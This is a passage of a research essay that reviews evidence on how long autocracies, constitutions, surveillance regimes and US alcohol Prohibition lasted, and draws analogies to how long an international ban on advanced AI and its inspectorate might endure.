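*Wahlen, Strategien autokratischer Herrschaftssicherung und das Überleben autokratischer Regierungen* (Lueders and Croissant 2014) tests which of the three pillars made rulers less likely to lose, using up to 265 elections in 68 electoral autocracies between 1990 and 2009. It separates hegemonic regimes, where the opposition has almost no chance, from competitive ones, where it has an unfair but real chance.

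In hegemonic regimes, co-optation and hard repression, such as violence against opponents, made defeat less likely, while soft repression, such as limits on freedom of assembly, made defeat more likely. Legitimation had no statistically significant effect. In competitive regimes, the model did not explain who won.

This result may not count against the view that legitimacy keeps rulers in power, because Lueders and Croissant measured legitimation by protest in most of their models, and a poor measure can hide a real effect. If little protest reflected contentment in some countries and fear in others, the estimated effect of contentment would shrink towards zero.

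Steffen Kailitz and Dag Tanneberg raised a different objection in 2015. As Gerschewski recounts it, they argued that elections a ruler can lose come at the end of a chain of escalation. A dictator whose pillars are all strong doesn't hold such elections, so the pillars may already have largely stabilized the regime, or failed to, before any votes are cast. Lueders and Croissant replied to another of their criticisms that they had never claimed to test the model on all autocracies. Gerschewski agreed with Lueders and Croissant on that point, but agreed with Kailitz and Tanneberg that the test left out the step before such elections are held.

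A regime can survive its incumbents' defeat in an election. Iranian voters defeated incumbents in 1997, at the start of Mohammad Khatami's reformist period, and again in 2004, towards its end. Schneider and Maerz (2017) point out in *Legitimation, cooptation, and repression and the survival of electoral autocracies* that Iran stayed authoritarian throughout.

Schneider and Maerz reanalysed the same elections by scoring each case between 0 and 1 for how fully it belongs to a set, such as regimes with strong ideological legitimation. They then looked for combinations of sets whose members nearly all share an outcome. A regression estimates what one pillar adds while the others stay fixed, which may be the wrong thing to estimate if ideology helps only when there is also a party to spread it and police to back it up.

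Schneider and Maerz found that no single pillar mattered by itself. Two combinations were associated with survival, a "rigid" and an "adaptive" kind of authoritarianism, which differed mainly in how the rulers justified themselves. The model explained poorly why rulers lost. Schneider and Maerz knowingly reused the same flawed measures of legitimation. Autocrats also rarely lose elections, which makes it easy to find combinations that seem to be associated with winning. They used checks designed for that problem, but the small number of defeats still limits what anyone can learn about them.

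Gerschewski noticed that the two combinations resembled a pair he had already proposed. *The Two Logics of Autocratic Rule* develops the idea using 45 East Asian regimes since the Second World War, ranging from North Korea to Singapore. An over-politicising regime mobilises people behind an ideology, builds up an internal enemy, and represses it harshly. A de-politicising regime tries to keep people out of politics by giving them prosperity and order, and mostly uses milder repression. In his 2017 reply, Gerschewski reports that one or the other pattern could largely explain the stability of these regimes.

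Over-politicisation needs at least the appearance of belief from the public, while de-politicisation aims for something like acquiescence. If both work, a regime may last without broad agreement so long as it keeps delivering benefits and people don't organise. But Gerschewski selected and interpreted the cases himself, and all of them come from one region. He also doesn't claim that a regime will collapse when its stabilising combination is missing.

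The book recounts a 1967 report by an East German diplomat in North Korea, who described a polling booth with an unsharpened pencil. When an older woman politely asked what to do with her ballot paper, officials led her to the box and made her put it in. Gerschewski remarks that rulers who manipulate elections in this way also lose information about what people think.

Better measures would still leave cause and effect uncertain. Regimes that survive write the schoolbooks, and their opponents emigrate or die. Hume expected support to grow with age for much the same reason. A researcher who found more support in old regimes than in young ones therefore couldn't tell whether support had kept them in power. Measuring support first and then tracking which regimes survive would help, but good harvests or high oil prices could still cause both.

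### Regimes born in revolution

Some of the longest-lived modern autocracies began by killing, imprisoning or driving out a large part of the population that opposed them. The Soviet Union lasted about seven decades, and the communist governments of China, Vietnam and Cuba outlived it. Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way argue in *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022) that such regimes last because of their violent origins. Revolutionaries provoke civil or foreign wars by attacking powerful interests at home and abroad. If they win, they have a united leadership, a loyal army they built themselves, and few surviving rivals such as churches, landowners or independent officers.

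The survival of governments that emerged from civil wars is hard to reconcile with the view that lasting orders need broad consent. The losers of those wars didn't agree to the outcome, and several of the governments later caused famines and still stayed in power.

However, the revolutionaries believed in what they were doing, and so did many of the officers and officials who had fought beside them. Levitsky and Way's account therefore fits a narrower claim, that an order needs legitimacy mainly among its enforcers. Kailitz and Stockemer accept that a shared struggle unites a new elite, but think the struggle explains less as time passes. Later officials often profess the ideology without believing in it, and stay because the regime gives them and their children a good position.

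Revolutionary regimes also face severe risks early on. The Khmer Rouge, who took over Cambodia in 1975, provoked a war with Vietnam that drove them from power in less than four years. The revolutionary regimes known for lasting a long time are the ones that survived this early stage.

An AI agency could hardly copy the method. Its inspectors would come from governments that distrust each other, and most would not have been through a struggle together. A narrowly avoided disaster might give them some of the same commitment, but later inspectors would only learn about it in training.

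### Constitutions and the case for inclusion

Constitutions look more like treaties than regimes do, because they are texts that the parties can amend, ignore or replace. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied national constitutions since 1789 in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) and put the typical lifespan at 19 years, coincidentally the term Jefferson wanted. If the risk of a constitution ending were the same every year, it would be about 3.6% a year, the same as the estimate for monarchies.

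*The Endurance of National Constitutions* finds that constitutions tend to last longer when they are inclusive, flexible and specific. An inclusive constitution is one that more groups help write and have a stake in. A flexible one is fairly easy to amend, so people don't need to replace it when circumstances change. A specific one settles more questions in detail, and the detailed bargaining also gives the groups involved something to lose if they have to start again.

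Inclusion is the closest this literature comes to a direct test of consent, and the result fits Weingast's model. But countries whose main groups already get along can hold inclusive negotiations more easily, and they might have kept any reasonable constitution. Part of the apparent benefit of flexibility may also come from how constitutions are counted. Rewriting half a constitution through amendments counts as survival, even though making the same changes through a new text would count as replacement.

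The MIRI text is the more flexible of the two draft AI treaties, and the version on the *If Anyone Builds It* website is the more inclusive. If the findings on constitutions carry over, the ideal treaty would be one that many governments help write and that no single government can stop the others from amending. That is difficult to achieve when the United States and China would each want a veto.

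### Orders imposed from outside

American officials drafted Japan's constitution in about a week in 1946, during the occupation, and it then went more than 75 years without an amendment. The American-backed constitution that Afghanistan adopted in 2004 lasted until the Taliban returned in 2021. An imposed constitution can clearly last, but Japan's did so partly because many Japanese came to value it, including voters who wanted to keep its ban on waging war. It may have gained later the support that an inclusive drafting process is meant to provide from the start.

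Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten found in *Forced to Be Free?* (2013) that regime change imposed by foreign powers rarely leads to democracy. It does better where conditions were already favourable, for example in richer countries, and where the intervening state builds institutions as well as replacing a leader. They studied whether countries became democratic, not how long the imposed order lasted. Downes comes closer to the second question in *Catastrophic Success* (2021), where he argues that foreign-imposed regime change makes civil war and the violent removal of leaders more likely. An imposed leader has to please both the foreign patron and the people at home, who often want opposite things, so satisfying one makes the other more dangerous to the leader.

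A government that joined an AI ban because of sanctions could end up in the same position. Washington and Beijing would want it to open its data centres to inspectors, while its own voters or generals might see every inspection as a humiliation. It would then have good reason to evade the rules while claiming to comply.

Eastern Europe is the best evidence that an imposed order can last a long time. Kailitz and Stockemer name East Germany, Hungary and Poland as places where Soviet occupation imposed communism. Those regimes lasted about forty years, which would be long enough for some versions of an AI ban. Moscow kept them in place by force when it had to, sending tanks into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Once it became clear in 1989 that the Soviet Union would not send tanks again, the governments fell within months. Their survival had depended on decisions made in another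 country, and their own police forces could not replace Soviet protection.

### From states to a single rule

A regime can survive by reversing its policies. The Chinese Communist Party abolished most private business in the 1950s and began to let it return in the late 1970s, and survival studies count this as one unbroken regime. An AI ban can't survive this way, because allowing the forbidden work would defeat its purpose. Regime lifespans may therefore overstate how long a single controversial rule would last.

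Leaving a treaty is also much easier than overthrowing a state. A rebel risks prison or death, while a government can leave the MIRI agreement with 12 months' notice if it gives up its AI hardware. But states are more likely targets for coups, which people stage to control taxes, armies and patronage. An inspectorate has little like this to seize unless it also controls powerful AI.

A ban that depends on several governments also fails if any essential one withdraws. Suppose it needs two great powers, each with an independent 2% chance per year of a political change that ends its commitment. The ban then has about a 4% chance of failing each year and about a 13% chance of lasting 50 years. If each government's risk were 0.2%, the chance of lasting 50 years would be about 82%. The yearly chance of a change of government is far higher than either risk figure, but new leaders often keep the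 treaties they inherit, especially when the other side is still complying.

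## Evidence from states that already use mass surveillance

Most of the regimes in those statistics relied on police who opened letters and listened at doors. Since about 2000, many governments have added internet monitoring, cameras and facial recognition, and researchers have begun to measure whether these tools help those governments stay in power. The results are only weak evidence of what AI enforcers could do, and the most detailed ones come from China.

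### Facial recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined news reports of 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 with a database of about three million Chinese government contracts. They identified 28,023 contracts between security agencies, mostly police, and companies that make facial-recognition AI. When unrest in a prefecture (usually a city and its surroundings) rose by one standard deviation, security agencies' purchases from these companies rose there by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

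Measuring whether the purchases reduce unrest is harder. Police buy more facial recognition in places with more protests, so a simple comparison could make the technology look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using local weather, such as thunder and rain, which helps predict where else unrest will break out on days when people are protesting somewhere in China. They then checked whether the same weather led to less unrest in prefectures that had already bought more facial recognition.

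An extra standard deviation of past police purchases of facial recognition reduced the effect of favourable weather on protests by about a quarter. Where police had bought both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras, the reduction was more than half, though cameras alone had no clear effect. Purchases by bodies such as hospitals, schools and state banks also made no clear difference, which makes it less likely that the result arose because well-run cities both bought more technology and had fewer protests. The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to about a half in the simplest version of the model.

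Police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought the technology, and more of the recruits went to desk jobs. In the two years after a first security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, a company also released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, roughly half of them for commercial customers, and became about three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues see a cycle in which the government buys better tools of control and the companies then improve them. If they are right, a regime's hazard rate could fall as its technology matures.

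But they measured local unrest, which is much less serious than the fall of a government, and they say they don't attribute China's stability mainly to AI. It would be generous to assume that a regime's yearly risk of collapse also fell by a quarter. If it did, a 4% risk would drop to 3%, and the chance of lasting 50 years would rise from 13% to 22%. That would help a dictator substantially, but an AI ban would need far better odds.

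### Arrests in place of welfare

Surveillance may also change what a government offers its critics. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) starts with a dictator who can't tell who hates him. He therefore spends on welfare and public services for everyone, hoping to satisfy moderate critics and leave the radicals without followers. If he can identify the radicals through surveillance, he can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

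Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that China's Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998. Its first phase connected population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. A local official in Sichuan told Xu that when a blacklisted petitioner books a ticket to Beijing, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the trip.

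Some areas finished this phase by 2005 and others later, so Xu could compare how their budgets changed. The data cover about 2,860 counties from 1994 to 2007. Security spending rose 4% to 12% more in counties with a finished system, depending on the statistical method. Welfare spending still grew in those counties, but by about 31 million yuan less per county than it otherwise would have, while security gained about 29 million. The total shortfall, including farming and education, was about 60% larger than the increase for security. Xu therefore doubts that counties held back welfare spending merely to pay for security.

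In the second phase, 660 pilot counties installed street cameras in three waves between 2008 and 2012. Using a list of 4,531 political detentions between 2006 and 2017, Xu found about 0.1 more detentions a year per pilot county, compared with an average of 0.13 across all counties. This increase is proportionally large but amounts to only about 60 extra recorded detentions a year across all the pilot counties. Xu also measured public services and found about 2% fewer hospital beds than expected in pilot counties, but no clear change in the number of welfare centres or schoolchildren.

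The budget results are less certain than the prisoner results. Xu used awards that the ministry gave to about 40 prefectures to identify the counties that finished early, and energetic police departments might have won both awards and bigger budgets anyway. The spending data also cover only two years after 2005.

Here, surveillance seems to have replaced support that the government was paying for. In Gerschewski's terms, welfare buys specific support, which is different from a belief that the party has a right to rule. The political scientists Dragu and Lupu reach a related conclusion using a game-theoretic model, in which governments respond to better technology with more preventive repression because they expect their opponents to use the technology too.

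By 2017, pilot and non-pilot counties were detaining about the same number of people. Xu suggests that police may already have arrested most of the dissidents, or that dissidents may have learned to hide, but can't test either explanation.

### Dictatorships that use digital repression

Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright looked beyond China in *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy* (Foreign Affairs, 2020). They combined a count of protests, V-Dem's expert ratings of digital repression (censorship, internet shutdowns and online surveillance), and the data on autocratic breakdowns that Frantz and Wright had worked on with Geddes.

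"The Digital Dictators" reports that dictatorships that rely on digital repression face a lower risk of protest. It also reports that this matters more than it used to. Coups ended about a third of the autocracies that fell between 1946 and 2000, but only around 9% of those that fell between 2001 and 2017, when mass movements brought down twice as many as coups did. Of 91 dictatorships that had lasted more than a year, 37 collapsed between 2000 and 2017. The survivors had significantly higher average levels of digital repression than those that fell.

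The article calls the heaviest users of digital repression "among the most durable" dictatorships. The same three researchers were more cautious that month in a working paper, *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020), where they described the link with durability as relatively small and statistically insignificant, though their finding on protest is firmer. They also say they can't establish whether digital repression makes regimes last. A government needs money and some years in power before it can build a surveillance system, so long-lasting regimes might have more surveillance even if it didn't help them survive.

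They also report that the typical dictatorship ruled for about ten years between 1946 and 2000, and for nearly 25 years since. If this is the average age of existing regimes, it would rise whenever fewer new dictatorships appeared, even if the existing ones became no more secure. The number of collapses is a better measure of security. If all 91 dictatorships had been in power from the start of 2000, 37 collapses in 18 years would mean that about 3% of surviving regimes collapsed each year. Some began later, so the true rate is probably higher. Kailitz and Stockemer's estimate for monarchies is similar, at 3.6%.

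Frantz and colleagues found that dictatorships that increased digital repression also tended to increase torture and killing, probably because digital tools helped them identify targets. The effects of digital and physical repression are hard to separate in individual cases. In Cambodia, antigovernment protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017, which Kendall-Taylor and colleagues attribute partly to online monitoring and new powers over telecoms companies. But Cambodia's government had also used force against protesters, and in 2017 its highest court dissolved the main opposition party.

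Digital repression sometimes backfires. Feldstein, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks it lowers the odds of a successful challenge to the government but doesn't always work. In September 2025, Nepal's elected government blocked 26 social media platforms. Young people who were already angry about corruption held mass protests. Police killed at least 19 of them on the first day, and the prime minister resigned the next day.

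### East Germany's informers

Before digital surveillance, the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, probably came closer than any other agency to watching everyone. By 1989 it had almost 100,000 regular staff in a country of about 16 million. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues cite accounts of another 500,000 to two million informers, though the Stasi's own files suggest fewer than 200,000 at the end.

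All this did not save the government. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig while armed police and soldiers stood ready, but nobody gave the order to shoot. The Stasi had been telling the leadership for months how discontented people were, so the leaders can't have lacked information. In the compliance inequality, the chance of detection p was still high, but the penalty F had collapsed because the Soviet Union no longer protected the government and local commanders would not fire on a crowd of that size.

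East Germany's Stasi informers did lasting harm. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021) compared neighbouring places on either side of the country's internal district borders. These places were much alike, except that their Stasi district offices recruited informers at different rates. After reunification, people in places that had had more informers per capita trusted each other and public institutions less and had lower incomes. In a 2016 version of the paper, they also found less self-employment, higher unemployment and more people moving away through the 1990s and 2000s.

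These measurements all date from after the regime's fall, so they can't show that distrust or poverty helped to bring it down. They do suggest a harm that survival statistics don't measure. If heavy surveillance makes people distrust institutions in general, an inspectorate that relied on it might find fewer people willing to report a hidden data centre.

### The end of zero-COVID

China's zero-COVID policy is a closer parallel to an AI ban than the survival of any regime is, because the policy was a single rule that stopped working if enforcement lapsed. From 2020, residents had to show a health code on their phones to enter shops, offices and trains, and authorities sealed off whole districts after a few infections. The system still needed huge numbers of people to take swabs, guard gates and deliver food. Deng, Demes and Chen, in *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, describe this combination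 of digital technology and neighbourhood organisations as typical of how China is now governed.

In June 2022, local officials in Henan province misused China's COVID-19 health code system by turning red the codes of more than a thousand people, many of whom had planned to protest about frozen bank deposits.

On 24 November 2022 a fire killed ten people in a block of flats in Urumqi, a city that had been under Covid restrictions for more than three months. Many Chinese people believed that the restrictions had stopped residents escaping, which officials denied. Crowds gathered in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities over the next few days. Some protesters held up blank sheets of paper, and a few called for Xi Jinping to resign. The government dropped most of its Covid restrictions on 7 December.

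At least two pressures besides protest helped end the policy. The Omicron variant spread so fast that daily cases reached a record of about 40,000 in late November despite widespread lockdowns. The economy grew by only 3% in 2022, against a target of about 5.5%. The government had already begun to loosen the rules on 11 November, two weeks before the fire.

However, the policy ended abruptly, which suggests that the protests had some effect. Only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster vaccine, and pharmacies soon ran out of fever medicine. A government working to its own timetable would probably have prepared better and avoided reopening in winter. Losing control of the virus could also explain the hurry, so it can't be attributed to the protests alone. Most likely, Omicron and the cost of the policy would have ended it within months anyway, and the protests brought the date forward.

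Afterwards, police stopped people to search their phones and used location data to trace those who had attended, and the protests died out. The same surveillance protected the government from its critics but could not keep the government's most important rule in force. Omicron made each missed infection more dangerous, just as better algorithms would make each missed cluster of chips more dangerous, and watching citizens more closely couldn't compensate for that.

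### Do people come to accept being watched?

Cameras may not do the same harm that the Stasi did. Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022) summarises research in which Xu compared digital surveillance with surveillance by human informers. Both discouraged people from taking part in politics. But people find a camera less intrusive than a neighbour who might betray them, so Xu expects digital surveillance to expand without much resistance. A government might therefore be able to deter political participation while causing less resentment.

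How much surveillance people accept may depend on what they think it is for. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, ran two survey experiments in China with more than 2,000 respondents in total. Everyone read about the benefits of digital surveillance, and some also read about the government's aim of controlling people. Respondents then judged four increasingly intrusive measures, starting with cameras in public places. Chen and Zhan argue that people weigh each measure's risks and benefits and may accept one while rejecting another. If so, some people who now accept surveillance could stop accepting it once they learned more about how the state uses the data. Respondents may also have been afraid to object, which would make acceptance look higher than it is.

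Governments also use technology to win people over. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Rory Truex, who found that online consultation improved less educated citizens' view of the Chinese Communist Party. Newer AI could also help governments hide discontent. TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* (March 2025) described 133,000 examples for teaching a language model to flag sensitive posts, including complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty. Such a system could recognise veiled criticism that keyword filters miss. It would also make Kuran's problem worse, because citizens would see even less of each other's anger, and officials who relied on the public internet might see less of it too.

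Surveillance may deter people less over time. In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, Chen and Zhan argue that people who know they are being watched start to police themselves and each other, but that the effect weakens as they get used to the cameras and learn how rarely anyone punishes small offences. A government could restore the effect by punishing more people, but this would cost money and lose it some goodwill.

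Together, the Chinese studies are fairly good evidence that surveillance can replace some of the benefits a government would otherwise have to provide to keep ordinary people quiet. The evidence that it makes people believe in the government's right to rule is much weaker. Data covering less than twenty years can't show whether surveillance only postpones a crisis, because China would look calm today whether the technology had made dissent harmless or the country was heading for a collapse like those in Eastern Europe in 1989.

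None of these governments has tried to do without loyal enforcers. Police still have to stop the petitioner on her way to Beijing, and someone has to decide how to respond to a crowd of 70,000. Xu points out that a ruler who needs fewer soldiers and informers is safer from them. This is a step towards the order that Finnveden and colleagues imagine, but the ruler still depends on the remaining soldiers and informers to obey.

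A treaty would also need to monitor governments, and we can learn almost nothing about that from the Chinese evidence. Police can install cameras without protesters' consent, but the United States could refuse to let inspectors into a data centre, and facial recognition wouldn't overcome that refusal.

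## Case study: alcohol Prohibition in the United States

Unlike zero-COVID, which China's government imposed without asking the public, Prohibition began with about as much formal consent as the US Constitution provides for. It still lasted less than fourteen years, from January 1920 to December 1933. Because Americans had agreed to it, Prohibition is a good case for studying how a rule loses consent and whether that loss is what ends it.

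### How Americans agreed to the ban

To amend the US Constitution, supporters need two-thirds of each house of Congress and three-quarters of the states. The Eighteenth Amendment banned making, selling and transporting "intoxicating liquors" for drinking. García-Jimeno's *The Political Economy of Moral Conflict* (2011) reports that 140 Democrats and 138 Republicans voted for it in the House, while 64 Democrats and 62 Republicans voted against it, so the parties split in almost the same way. Of the 48 states, 46 ratified it. Campaigners had already spent decades winning local bans. No more than 15% of counties had some form of prohibition in 1900, but almost 80% did just before the amendment.

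The *Report on the Enforcement of the Prohibition Laws of the United States* (1931) identified some gaps in this consent. It was the work of the National Commission on Law Observance and Enforcement, which President Herbert Hoover had set up and which is usually called the Wickersham Commission after its chairman. The commission noted that most voters had not chosen their state legislators with the amendment in mind, and that many men were away at war. It doubted that either fact had changed the result, but thought they gave people grounds for resentment.

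More seriously, the amendment didn't define "intoxicating". Congress defined it after the states had ratified, in the Volstead Act, which set the limit at 0.5% alcohol and so banned ordinary beer. Blocker writes in *Did Prohibition Really Work?* (2006) that the definition stunned the brewers. It also shocked voters who had wanted to close the saloons and control other people's drinking but saw nothing wrong with their own. The Act let people keep liquor at home for themselves and their guests, and it exempted sacramental wine and medical prescriptions. Households could make "nonintoxicating" cider and fruit juice, and juries had to decide what "nonintoxicating" meant.

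### Did people drink less?

Illegal alcohol sales went unrecorded during Prohibition, so economists have to estimate consumption from its effects. In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, Miron and Zwiebel used statistics on mental illness, deaths (such as those from cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking can cause) and crime (such as arrests for drunkenness). They estimate that drinking fell at first to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose to 60–70% of that level within several years.

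These proxies have problems. Arrests depend on how the police choose to enforce the law. Cirrhosis deaths drop soon after heavy drinkers stop, because the liver partly recovers, but can take years to rise after people start drinking again, so they probably understate the rebound. The recession of 1920–21 may also have contributed to the early drop. Boston University's *The 100th Anniversary of Prohibition Reminds Us That Bans Rarely Work* gives the end of that recession as a likely reason drinking recovered, since people had money again.

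Other estimates of the ban's effect are smaller. According to American Heritage, the cirrhosis death rate fell from 14.8 per 100,000 people in 1907 to 7.1 in 1920 and never rose above 7.5 in the 1920s. Most of that fall came before national Prohibition could have had much effect. Dills and Miron (2004), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, compared states and periods to separate the causes, and concluded that the national ban cut cirrhosis by about 10–20% while state bans had almost no effect. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, suggested that the ban might even have slightly increased drinking, perhaps because black-market suppliers could evade the law cheaply and so did not need to raise prices much.

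The price data are hard to reconcile with that explanation. In an analysis for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Mark Thornton cites figures showing that the price of beer rose by more than 700% and that of spirits by 270%. Sellers preferred spirits because they were more compact and therefore easier to hide. Americans probably drank less overall under Prohibition, but by the late 1920s consumption had risen much of the way back to its earlier level.

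Blocker thinks the ban partly succeeded. It wiped out the full-strength beer industry, which had 1,300 breweries in 1916 and none ten years later. After repeal, Americans drank 1.2 gallons of pure alcohol a year per person of drinking age, compared with 2.6 before the ban, and they didn't pass the old peak until the early 1970s. The Depression explains some of this, but it hardly explains the low figures of the prosperous 1950s.

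Levine and Reinarman argue in *From Prohibition to Regulation* that Prohibition's supporters were utopians who expected it to solve the country's main social and economic problems, and that it was not a public health campaign. People who had been promised empty prisons were bound to be disappointed by a modest fall in liver disease. An AI ban would have to meet an even stricter standard, because cutting attempts to build superintelligence by a third might save nobody, whereas the same reduction in drinking saves many lives.

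### Smugglers, grape growers and doctors

Violations were small and cautious at first. The Wickersham Commission thought this was because lawbreakers lacked organisation, didn't know how far federal agents would go, and faced uncertain demand while some drinkers still had private stocks. After 1921, breaking the law proved much easier than anyone had expected. Smugglers could use almost 12,000 miles of coast and nearly 3,000 miles of border along the Great Lakes and connecting rivers. Domestic stills later produced enough to meet demand.

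Much of the raw material for illicit alcohol was legal. Corn sugar production rose sixfold between 1919 and 1929, and the commission believed most of it went into illicit whisky. Grape growers sold a concentrate that customers could dilute and ferment into wine. This trade gave many otherwise law-abiding people a financial interest in weak enforcement.

People also abused the medical exemption, which was supposed to respect doctors' judgement. Some drugstores bought books of prescriptions that doctors had already signed, or mixed bootleg liquor with licensed stock so that their records still balanced. Honest doctors disliked having to write each patient's ailment on a form that went into public files, and being allowed to prescribe only a fixed amount. Many general practitioners therefore refused to apply for a permit, and instead told patients what to drink and left them to get it from bootleggers.

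### States and courts stop enforcing

The amendment gave Congress and the states "concurrent power" to enforce the ban. The Anti-Saloon League, the main lobby behind the amendment, expected state police to do most of the enforcement, and Congress paid for only a small federal force. Under concurrent power, however, any state could legally leave enforcement to Washington.

New York passed a state enforcement law in 1921 and repealed it in 1923. The amendment still applied there, but state police no longer had a state law to enforce. Montana repealed its law in 1926, Wisconsin in 1929 and Massachusetts in 1930. These states defected as enforcers without having to withdraw from anything or openly break a promise. A government could do the same under an AI treaty by staying a member and cutting the inspectors' budget.

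Other enforcers gave up less openly. Courts held "bargain days", when defendants pleaded guilty in return for a small fine. In the year to June 1930, about 41% of convictions in federal courts led to some form of imprisonment, but in three congested city districts only 4% to 6% did. Large bootlegging organisations could treat such fines as a business expense. Courts were lenient partly because they were overloaded, as federal liquor cases had increased sevenfold in five years, and partly because some judges and juries shared the local view of the law.

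The Wickersham Commission described police, prosecutors and politicians taking bribes in towns of every size, and pointed out that no practicable salary could compete with the money available to bootleggers. In Hume's terms, an enforcer's opinion of interest now favoured the bootleggers.

Enforcement had mixed results even in the two most supportive states in the report. Kansas had banned alcohol for over fifty years, and most of its people wanted strict enforcement. A 1930 survey rated enforcement "fairly normal" across most of the state, but fair or bad in the main cities and bad in the mining districts. Virginia had a special enforcement department that worked well with federal agents, yet arrests for drunkenness in Richmond rose by more than a third in five years. Statewide support clearly helped, but the customers were in the cities, and it couldn't make up for indifference there.

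### Who got punished

The historian Lisa McGirr argues in *The War on Alcohol* (2016) that enforcement fell hardest on immigrants, Black Americans and the poor. In Williamson County, Illinois, for example, the Ku Klux Klan raided the homes of Italian immigrants in the name of Prohibition. McGirr thinks this treatment helped push working-class ethnic voters towards the Democrats, who later ended the ban.

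The Wickersham Commission had reported some of the same resentment at the time. Agents found it much easier to padlock a speakeasy (an illegal bar) than a large hotel with influential owners. Wealthy people could buy pure liquor and drink it at home or in their clubs, while poorer people risked being poisoned by reworked industrial alcohol. Workers also resented employers who praised Prohibition for keeping employees sober but drank themselves. Levi's quasi-voluntary compliance depends on people believing that others are complying, and under Prohibition they could see that the rich weren't.

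Congress responded to widespread violation with harsher penalties. The Increased Penalties Act of 1929, known as the Jones Act, raised the maximum prison term for a first offence of making or selling liquor from six months to five years, and the maximum fine from $1,000 to $10,000. But prosecutors then charged most minor offenders by a simpler procedure, which made plea bargaining easier. The penalty F in the compliance inequality therefore rose in the statute but hardly at all in the crowded city courts. The commission complained that the Act also produced gross inequalities between sentences. Federal prisons were already filling up. The number of inmates serving more than a year rose from 5,268 in 1921 to 14,115 in 1930, when liquor offenders made up about a third of long-term inmates in the five main prisons.

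### The Wickersham Commission's verdict

The commission's report opposed repeal but found "no adequate observance or enforcement". Some members wanted to try enforcing the ban again with more agents and money, while others thought it had already proved unenforceable and wanted to revise it at once. The White House released an advance summary that emphasised the opposition to repeal (Hoover 1931, editor's note).

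The report was clearer on consent. The federal government could not enforce the ban without the states, and the states would not help unless local opinion supported it. The commissioners called it "axiomatic" that a reasonably free government can enforce a law only as far as normally law-abiding people agree with it. They offered only one comparison as evidence. Drug smugglers made enormous profits and could hide their goods more easily than bootleggers could, yet narcotics laws met only the difficulties natural to such a trade. The commission attributed this to determined public support everywhere.

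This comparison is suggestive, but narcotics also had far fewer users than alcohol, so police had fewer people to catch and juries had less sympathy for them. An AI ban might resemble the narcotics laws more than Prohibition in this respect, since very few people want to train a frontier model themselves.

### How communities changed their minds

García-Jimeno, an economist, built a model of how Prohibition lost support. In the model, people's moral views about alcohol are fixed, but their beliefs about whether the ban will raise crime can change. Each community decides how strictly to enforce the law. Enforcement affects the number of murders because it pushes out the less violent sellers and diverts police from other crimes. People then revise their beliefs based on the murder rate and choose a new level of enforcement.

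Suppose, for example, that voters in a town start out 80% sure that the ban won't raise crime, and that each year's murder rate is twice as likely if the ban raises crime as if it doesn't. After two years they are 50% sure, and after four years 20%. In a town that barely enforces the law, the murder rate is weaker evidence about the law's effects. If each year's rate there is only 1.2 times as likely if the ban raises crime, voters who also start at 80% are still 66% sure after four years.

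García-Jimeno fitted the model to city data on policing, crime and alcohol laws, and in the final version of the study, from 2016, attributed a 15% rise in the homicide rate to Prohibition enforcement. As communities learned about this effect, they reduced enforcement, which let the alcohol market recover to 60% of its old size, close to Miron and Zwiebel's estimate. According to the 2011 version, nearly everybody began with very optimistic beliefs about the ban, and people who disapproved of drinking were the most optimistic.

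If this is right, people could withdraw their consent without changing their minds about alcohol. They had agreed to a ban that they expected to be peaceful and do little harm, and then saw the harm it did. But the model assumes that people learned mainly from crime, so its fit to the data can't prove that they did. Learning from crime also doesn't explain every defection. García-Jimeno attributes New York's repeal in 1923 mostly to the moral views of its large urban population, because crime had not yet peaked. People in New York's cities may never have consented to Prohibition, even though the state's legislators had voted for it.

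### Was it the Depression?

Blocker attributes the repeal of Prohibition to the economy. In 1928, after eight years of bootlegging and gang violence, Americans elected Hoover, who supported the ban, over Al Smith, who opposed it. Four years later, during the Great Depression, they elected Franklin Roosevelt, who wanted repeal. Special state conventions then ratified the Twenty-First Amendment, which ended the ban in December 1933. The arguments that persuaded voters were about jobs and taxes. *Alcohol as cultural asset*, a German history of drinking, also attributes repeal to the economic crisis and the wish to tax alcohol again.

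Between 1919 and 1929, annual federal revenue from taxes on spirits fell from $365 million to less than $13 million, and revenue from taxes on beer and similar drinks fell from $117 million to almost nothing. But the government had managed without this money throughout the 1920s, so the loss can't explain repeal by itself. The shortfall became pressing when the Depression shrank other tax revenue and left millions of people needing relief.

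The 1928 election is also weaker evidence of support for Prohibition than Blocker suggests. The economy was booming, and Smith was a Catholic at a time when many Protestants would not vote for one. New York, Montana and Wisconsin had dropped their enforcement laws before the stock market crashed in October 1929. García-Jimeno finds that the share of votes against Prohibition in alcohol referendums rose by about 30 percentage points in the Northeast, 20 in the Midwest and West, and 10 in the South, though some of the later votes came during the Depression.

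Most plausibly, enforcement failed in the big cities during the 1920s because residents no longer consented to the law, and the Depression then created the national majorities needed for repeal, which thirteen states could have blocked. Without the Depression, Prohibition might have stayed in the Constitution for many more years while much of the country ignored it.

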